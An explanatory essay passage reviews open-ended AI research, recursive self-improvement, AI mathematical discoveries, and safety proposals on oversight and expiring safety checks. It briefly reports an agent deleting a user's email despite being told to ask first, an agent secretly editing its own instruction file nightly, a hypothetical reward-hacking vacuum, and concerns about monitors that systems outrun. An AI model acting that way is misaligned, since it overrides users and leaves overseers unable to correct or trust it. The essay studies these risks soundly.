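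Evolutionary search has had some of the clearest successes. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve combines a language model that writes programs with an evolutionary search over them. *From AGI to ASI* credits it with faster algorithms for matrix multiplication and with improvements to chip circuits that are in production. In 2024, Sakana AI, a Japanese company that favours open-ended systems over "brute-force scaling", used a language model in an evolutionary loop to invent a training algorithm called DiscoPOP.

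At least one of the position paper's authors, Tim Rocktäschel, now has a commercial stake in its thesis. He has since co-founded Recursive Superintelligence, which was valued at $4.65 billion when it launched in May, according to Tech.eu's *Recursive Superintelligence emerges from stealth with $650M raise* (2026). GV, one of the lead investors, lists him as a co-founder on its page *Recursive Superintelligence*, along with Jeff Clune, who co-authored the Darwin Gödel Machine, a coding agent that rewrites its own code. According to The Decoder's *AI startup Recursive emerges from stealth with $650 million*, the company said in its launch announcement that the fastest path to superintelligence is AI that improves itself through "open-ended algorithms that drive endless innovation".

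Recursive's research system works in a loop. It comes up with a change, writes the code, tests whether the change helps, and uses the result to plan its next test. Recursive's *First Steps Toward Automated AI Research* (2026) gives results on three benchmarks. On NanoChat, which involves training a language model on a fixed budget, the system lowered the loss from 0.9372 to 0.9109. On the NanoGPT speedrun, a race to train a small model, it cut the time from 79.7 seconds to 77.5. Both are improvements of about 3%. The third benchmark was for code that runs on graphics chips. Amazon's *Recursive signs $410 million multi-year collaboration with AWS to scale self-improving AI* adds that the system beat a record on a leaderboard where people had competed for two years.

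Recursive then used its system to help build Flint, a free coding model. Constantin (2026) reports in *Recursive Flint is a free laptop coding model built largely by AI* that a small team of people and agents made the model in under four months. The system worked on the data, the training recipes and the model's design. Flint has 40 billion parameters but uses only 2.5 billion of them for each piece of text, so it can run on a laptop.

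These systems learn from their own results, as the position paper recommended. But a system can improve many times without getting better at improving itself. Huxiu's *递归自我改进（RSI）科普综述* (2026), a Chinese survey of self-improving AI, illustrates this with AIDE², a system that ran unattended for eight days and found seven successive improvements to itself. These improvements also helped on tasks it had not seen. Nobody has shown that the later versions were better at finding the next improvement, and according to the survey, there was no known public evidence as of September that any system had managed this. Owen (2026) likewise concludes in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* that AI cannot yet do so, based on early evidence from a test called InnovationEval.

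An ASI could be open-ended without improving at an accelerating rate, so this evidence does not count against the paper's main claim. But it does suggest that some of the paper's hoped-for "few remaining steps" are difficult.

### Discoveries and streams of discoveries

AI systems have now made discoveries that people had failed to make. *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere* (GeekRadar, December 2026) describes six papers in which an internal OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture. The model constructed "exotic" spheres, which match the ordinary four-dimensional sphere continuously but not smoothly. *DeepMind says it has proven a case of the Cohen-Lenstra conjecture* (Radar Digital, December 2026) reports that in the same week a team of Google DeepMind's agents, guided by the mathematician Carlo Pagano, proved one case of a set of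 predictions in number theory.

These results make it hard to argue that AI can only repeat what is in its training data. They don't show that any system is open-ended, because the definition applies to a sequence of artifacts and each result is a single achievement. People had also posed both problems in advance. *From AGI to ASI* mentions hundreds of mathematical manuscripts that OpenAI generated in one batch, which are closer to a sequence. To apply the definition to them, someone would have to test whether mathematicians find later results harder to predict than earlier ones, and whether reading the earlier ones helps them predict the later ones.

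Two studies from 2026 look at sequences of ideas directly, though neither measures an observer's prediction errors. In *Can LLM Agents Discover?*, Bhushan, Zhang and Wang (2026) gave AI agents ten machine-learning competitions and compared their solutions with 877 to 3,747 human solutions per competition. A language model rated each solution from 0 to 4 on how far it departed from the most similar human work. Agents running GPT-5 averaged 1.42, against 0.74 for human gold medallists. As a check, the researchers also scored solutions to the wrong competition. These averaged 2.39, so the agents' solutions were not simply irrelevant. However, only 21% of the GPT-5 runs did well enough to earn a medal.

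In one run, an agent classifying diseases of cassava leaves reached the maximum novelty score on its fourth attempt. It then kept refining that approach and got the same accuracy six times in a row. Similarly, in Lehman and Stanley's maze without outer walls, novelty was easy to find but of little use. Bhushan and colleagues also found that an agent's successive attempts became less novel compared with its own earlier ones. The same happened to human competitors, but more slowly. The agents had at most ten attempts and used models that are now old, so the study is limited evidence of what current systems could do over months.

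In *Measuring the Creativity of Frontier LLMs in Automated Research*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran six newer models for 100 rounds each. Each round, the model proposed a change to a program that trains a small language model, and kept the change if it helped. Between 84% and 96% of the proposals were new in their details, but only 22% to 48% altered a setting or combination of settings that the model had not altered before. The rest tried new values for old settings or repeated earlier ideas.

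The broader kind of novelty seemed to matter. Proposals that changed new settings made up 37% of the total and produced 63% of the improvement. Models that explored more widely also tended to improve more (correlation 0.79), though six models are too few to establish this. GPT-5.5 changed the same settings as in the previous round 64 times out of 100. Most of the other models increasingly returned to old directions, but Kimi K3 tried new ones throughout.

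A small training program has a limited number of settings, so some of this decline was inevitable, as it was for POET's obstacle courses. A fairer test of endless discovery would let the model change the problem as well as the solution.

### Fixed concepts and fixed tests

*Beyond Fixed Representations* argues that current systems cannot do this. People supply both the concepts these systems search with and the test of whether they have succeeded. The paper calls the difficulty of inventing lasting new concepts the "vocabulary gap". Its example is a model that has never encountered mathematics and sees pictures of five apples, seven chairs and three people. The paper claims that no current system would form the concept of number from these pictures and keep it for later use.

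The paper also tries to define when a new concept is worth having for a family of tasks. The length of the concept's description, plus the lengths of the shortest solutions that use it, must be less than the total length of the shortest solutions without it. The concept must also make some tasks solvable within a given search budget that were not solvable within it before.

As written, the first condition adds almost nothing. An unsolved task counts as having an infinitely long solution, so whenever the second condition holds, the total length without the concept is infinite. A concept then passes if and only if it makes every task in the family solvable, regardless of how clumsy or useful it is. Assigning unsolved tasks a large finite length would avoid this.

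The "verifier gap" is the difficulty of judging a new concept before anyone knows what it is good for. Some ideas are just slow to test, such as a drug that needs years of trials, but for others the standard for judging them does not exist yet. The concept of entropy, for example, proved its worth largely through theories and technologies that people developed later. The paper points out that AI has advanced fastest in mathematics and programming, where a machine can check an answer immediately. The systems from AlphaEvolve to Recursive's also work on problems that a machine can check this way.

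Progress in those fields is therefore weak evidence about fields where nobody can write the test in advance. Even with a fixed test, though, a system can sometimes invent new concepts. A proof checker such as Lean accepts new definitions, so a system can define a concept while working on one proof and, if the concept is useful, use it to prove other things. The lack of a test is probably a more serious obstacle than the need for new concepts, since even a system that is good at inventing concepts would face it.

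*From AGI to ASI* discusses a similar worry, the "abstraction barrier", with a thought experiment. Suppose developers trained a modern model on as much text as today, but with only scientific knowledge from before Newton. According to the report, the model would be highly unlikely to reason its way to general relativity without concepts such as calculus and universal gravitation. It adds that if this barrier is real, the pace of physical experiments might limit progress.

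But a person with only the same books would not have arrived at relativity either. That took centuries of new instruments and measurements, and each generation built on the concepts of the last. The thought experiment therefore supports the position paper's view that an ASI will need "interaction with a source of evidence", but it does not show that a model trained on static data would fail if it had a laboratory and enough time.

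## What the paper says about safety, and what its critics add

A system that keeps producing things nobody expected may produce dangerous ones. Hughes and colleagues discuss this near the end of their paper, and they treat safety as part of building the system. People cannot use an open-ended system well if they cannot understand or steer it, so the authors describe solving its safety problems as "minimum specifications" for any such system worth building. They name five concerns, organised by how knowledge passes between people and AI.

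### Five concerns

One concern is AI that both creates things and acts in the world. A program that searches for new medicines could also find poisons. An agent may also carry a goal from training into a setting where the goal does harm, much as a taste for sugar once helped people find energy and now makes many of them ill. Or it may follow its instructions in a way nobody wanted. *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI* (Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman, 2020) gives the hypothetical example of a robot vacuum cleaner that is rewarded for collecting dirt and punctures its own bag so that it can collect the same dirt repeatedly.

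In 2024 the leading open-ended systems acted only in simulations, but AI agents now act on people's real accounts. Sheth and colleagues describe an incident in which OpenClaw, a popular AI agent, began deleting a user's email even though the user had told it to ask before acting. The software had lost that instruction when its working memory filled up and was condensed. The user could not stop the agent remotely. The agent wasn't searching for anything new, so the incident is more relevant to autonomous agents in general than to open-endedness.

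People also need to understand what AI creates, at least well enough to see why it matters. This is already difficult in mathematics. In August 2026, dozens of Claude agents wrote the first computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days. According to Anthropic, the proof contains 29,511 theorems and about 13 million lines of code, far more than anyone could read.

Even people who understand a system may be unable to guide it. Developers usually steer an AI system by changing its objective, but an open-ended system often has no clear objective, and it is unpredictable by design. Without guidance, it might produce obscure theorems or useless proteins. Hughes and colleagues suggest that people could help choose which results the system builds on, and that the system should alert them to unexpected and important results.

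Alman and Vassilevska Williams (2026), in *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP*, report that an Anthropic employee asked an internal version of Claude to verify and improve some cryptographic constructions whose security depends on a certain problem being hard. Claude instead found a faster way to solve the problem, which was welcome but close to the opposite of what the employee had asked for. It worked without human input throughout and produced 16 million tokens (short pieces of text).

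The fourth concern is whether society can adapt in time. Hughes and colleagues want decision-makers to be ready to change the rules quickly, including after the fact, because nobody can write rules in advance for unforeseen inventions. Mathematicians have begun to face this problem. Planet Musings' *Proofs and Prompts* (2026) describes a two-day meeting at Harvard in October, where 32 mathematicians from universities, government and industry discussed, among other things, how to evaluate and publish research now that AI can produce so much of it.

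Finally, some risks arise only when systems interact. In a flash crash, trading programs react to one another and prices collapse, even though each program may work as intended. Hughes and colleagues add that two systems that are each open-ended alone might interact in a way that stops both from producing anything new. They doubt that anyone can foresee all such problems, so they want systems that become safer by learning from failures, which works only if people can recover from those failures.

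### Understanding as a requirement

The paper's central argument about safety rests on its definition of open-endedness. If people can no longer follow what a system produces, the system is no longer learnable for them, so it is no longer open-ended for them. Keeping a system open-ended for people therefore requires keeping it understandable, which also makes it safer. The paper suggests using AI to explain the inner workings of other AI, though the explanations would have to keep up as the system grew more complex. It also suggests designing systems whose purpose is to teach people.

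The argument is appealing because it gives developers a selfish reason to do safety work, but people can often use things they don't understand. A medicine can work before anyone knows why, and mathematicians can rely on a proof that only a computer has checked. The Fermat proof shows how different checking a proof can be from understanding it. The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it* quotes a mathematician with a five-year grant to do the same work, who said the result "tells us nothing about mathematics".

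Learnability also concerns predicting what a system will make, which is different from knowing whether it is harmful. A chemist might get steadily better at predicting which molecules a system will design next without learning which of them are poisonous. The error measure could be chosen to track harm, so that learnability would mean getting better at predicting harm. But the novelty condition would then apply to the same measure, so there would always be a later molecule whose harm was harder to predict from what the chemist knew at a given moment.

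Nor does the definition stop a system from outrunning its observers. Suppose that an observer who has seen *t* artifacts predicts artifact *T* with an average error of

*T*² − *t*²

This error rises with *T* and falls with *t*, so the system is both novel and learnable. An observer who has seen 100 artifacts predicts artifact 101 with an error of 201, compared with 10,101 for an observer who has seen only 10. The observer keeps learning, yet the error on the very next artifact keeps growing, from 3 after one artifact to 21 after ten and 201 after a hundred.

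The definition also measures time by the number of artifacts produced rather than in hours. It assumes that the observer has studied every artifact so far, but a fast system could produce a thousand while its overseers were still reading the first. If people did fall behind, the system would no longer count as open-ended for humans, but it could keep working.

### Can people learn from superhuman systems?

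Some evidence suggests that they can. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) tried to teach people chess ideas from AlphaZero. They searched the activity of its neural network for patterns that could explain a plan lasting several moves, and kept only those that contained information missing from human games and that another AI could learn from. Then they gave four top grandmasters positions that illustrated these ideas. In one, most players would capture a pawn or piece with the rook and continue on the king's side, but AlphaZero moves its queen to begin regrouping on the other side of the board.

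After studying AlphaZero's choices, all four grandmasters became better at finding its moves. This is close to a direct test of learnability, since the players were predicting what the system would do. But there were only four players, all among the best in the world. The researchers had also selected the ideas for being teachable, so the study shows that people can learn some of AlphaZero's knowledge but doesn't measure how much.

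The algorithm that Claude found is better evidence, because people went on to make discoveries with it. It reduces the number of steps needed to solve two famous problems. The 3SUM problem is to determine whether any three numbers in a list of *n* add up to zero. The textbook method takes about *n*² steps, and researchers had long assumed that nobody could lower the exponent. The all-pairs shortest paths problem is to find the shortest route between every two points in a network, which takes about *n*³ steps. The new exponents are 1.9992 and 2.9995. For a list of a million numbers, that would save only about 1% of the steps, even ignoring overheads. But it refutes two hypotheses that researchers had used to argue that many other problems were hard.

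Both problems can be turned into multiplying two tables of numbers, where only some entries of the answer matter. Fast multiplication methods normally compute every entry. Claude's algorithm adapts a method from 1982 to skip work needed only for the unwanted entries. Alman and Vassilevska Williams simplified and strengthened the algorithm, and devised a version that can look up single entries on request.

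Within days, Karingula and Lovett (2026), in *A simplified proof of polynomial improvements for 3SUM and APSP*, shortened the explanation of the main step further, from about 18 pages to 7, but with slightly worse exponents. In November, Chan, Itakura and colleagues (2026), in *3SUM Made Simpler (Without Matrix Multiplication)*, solved 3SUM by a different method that takes about five pages to explain. They used the same approach to refute a related hypothesis about sums of five, seven or any larger odd number of terms, which Alman and Vassilevska Williams had left open.

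These people were unusually well placed to learn from the result. Alman and Vassilevska Williams are specialists who had already tried similar approaches without success. Because their field had spent years working out how its problems depend on one another, which few fields have done, they could quickly tell which other hypotheses failed. Claude also checked mathematical details for them, and Karingula and Lovett used a large group of AI agents to look for simplifications. Even so, several experts needed weeks to understand one discovery.

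They also had a finished proof to study, whereas people overseeing an agent need to know what it is doing while it works. The UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2026 that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning.

### Creativity against control

Four years before the DeepMind paper, Ecoffet and colleagues argued that creativity and control are in tension in open-ended AI. They pointed out that the designer of such a system, rather like the regulator of an economy, sets up incentives and sees what comes out instead of specifying the product.

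The incentives may therefore not lead to what the designer wanted, and the agents that emerge may have goals that differ from the incentives. Ecoffet and colleagues illustrate both problems by treating evolution as if its purpose were to create beneficial intelligence. Evolution rewards only survival and reproduction. It gave people drives such as hunger and sexual desire, which usually served those ends, but people now use birth control and pursue things like art and justice.

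Safety researchers usually try to close such gaps. Ecoffet and colleagues suggest that a gap might sometimes be desirable in open-ended AI, since nearly everything people value depends on their having escaped evolution's incentives. But human evolution is an unreliable guide to AI. People judge its outcome by values that it produced, so their approval is unsurprising, and other species might judge the outcome differently.

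Ecoffet and colleagues illustrate the tension by imagining two societies trying to invent the same technology. In one, scientists study whatever they like and share everything. In the other, a central agency decides what they study and whom they can tell. The free society probably discovers more, but it may also discover and publish new ways to build weapons.

Real attempts to steer evolution have had mixed results. Breeders produced tame foxes in only 30 generations, but the cane toads released in Australia did great ecological damage and failed to solve the problem they were brought in for. Ecoffet and colleagues therefore make few confident recommendations and mostly propose experiments. For example, researchers could run an open-ended search for a while, split it into identical copies and measure how far the copies drift apart by chance. They could also test whether a search can find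 the things on a desirable list without ever finding any on a forbidden list.

Control doesn't always reduce creativity. In Lehman and Stanley's maze experiments, novelty search worked well only while the outer walls kept the robots in. How much a constraint limits a search depends on whether it blocks useful discoveries or only distractions.

### Safety checks that expire

Sheth and colleagues adopt the 2024 definition and argue that safety work has to come before deployment. They first argued this in a 2025 workshop paper, *Safety is Essential for Responsible Open-Ended Systems*, which they revised for ICML 2026. The revised paper is not entirely consistent about timing. Its title refers to deployment, but in stating their position they call for action "before further development", and in replying to critics they deny that development should be broadly constrained.

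Several of the risks they list, such as unpredictability and loss of control, also appear in the DeepMind paper. They add that investigators may be unable to trace why a system did something, because small early differences can grow large. Open-ended search can also waste resources. For example, a system called FunSearch took about a million attempts to find a useful new method for packing items into bins.

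Their most distinctive claim is that a safety check stops being valid as the system changes. They cite an OpenClaw agent that set up a nightly task to add new instructions to the file governing its own behaviour. Nobody noticed for two weeks. Any test run before the change would have covered only an earlier version of the agent.

Their formula doesn't quite capture this danger. Let *R*(*t*, *T*) be the harm that an observer who has seen *t* artifacts expects from artifact *T*, and let ε be the most harm that is acceptable. Sheth and colleagues say that a check has failed if, for some later artifact *T′*,

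*R*(*t*, *T*) ≤ ε but *R*(*t*, *T′*) > ε

Both estimates use what the observer knew at time *t*. Suppose that ε is 1, and that after ten artifacts an inspector expects a harm of 0.5 from artifact 20 and 3 from artifact 50. The formula counts this as a failed check, but the inspector already knows that artifact 50 is too dangerous and can stop the system before it gets there. It would be much worse if the inspector expected only 0.5 from artifact 50 and raised the estimate to 3 after seeing artifact 49. A better formula would compare estimates of the same artifact at an earlier time *t* and a later time *s*:

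*R*(*t*, *T′*) ≤ ε < *R*(*s*, *T′*)

In this version, a wide safety margin should also make a check last longer. If the inspector's estimates are well calibrated, today's estimate equals the average of the inspector's possible later estimates. Since harm cannot be negative, the chance that a later estimate will exceed the limit ε is at most *R*(*t*, *T′*)/ε. With a limit of 1, an estimate of 0.1 therefore has at most a 10% chance of later exceeding that limit. But these chances add up over a long series of artifacts, and it is hard to stay calibrated about artifacts unlike anything seen before.

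### Speed, novelty and safety

Sheth and colleagues also claim that speed, novelty and safety form an "impossible triangle", where improving any two must worsen the third. They call this structural but don't derive it from the definition or anything else. Their example is again OpenClaw, which reportedly passed 300,000 users within 60 days. Its public library grew to more than 5,400 add-on skills, and a security audit found 512 vulnerabilities there. OpenClaw did grow fast with poor security, but this doesn't show that better security would have required slower growth or less novelty.

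A weaker claim is easier to defend, namely that speed, novelty and thorough checking trade off against each other while the inspectors' time and tools stay the same. Suppose the inspectors have 80 hours a day between them, and the system produces ten artifacts a day that each take eight hours to check. If the system speeds up, or its artifacts become so strange that each takes longer, the inspectors have to let some through without a full check. Better tools could improve all three at once. Proof checkers have done something like this for mathematics, although they guarantee only that a result is correct, not that it is harmless.

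Many of the remedies Sheth and colleagues propose would make it possible to inspect more. Automatic monitors that need little compute could check everything and pass suspicious cases to monitors that need more, or to people. Testers could attack the whole process as it runs, rather than one finished model. The overseers could also be open-ended systems that evolve alongside the system they watch, but then somebody would have to keep checking the overseers too.

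Other remedies would restrict the system by keeping it close to behaviour that people already know to be safe, making it obey a few fixed rules, or letting it act only in a sandbox, a closed environment where its actions have no outside effects. Sheth and colleagues also propose a budget for how much more complex or novel each artifact may be than the last. This is probably the most direct answer to a system that its observers can't keep up with, because it limits how surprising the next artifact can be, though it wouldn't limit where many small steps might eventually lead.

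The paper also answers three opposing views. One is that groups of AI agents will develop cooperative behaviour without outside control. Sheth and colleagues reply that cooperation in controlled settings may not last in open-ended ones, and that groups can also amplify failures. Another is that open-ended methods are useful for safety because they are good at generating varied attacks for testing models. Sheth and colleagues agree but say the same methods can produce failures that are harder to predict.

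The remaining view is that open-ended systems may be impossible to constrain without losing what makes them valuable. Sheth and colleagues reply that studying the risks early could preserve the benefits and avoid a clumsy overreaction later. This is a good reason to do the research, but it doesn't answer the objection that the research might not produce constraints that work.
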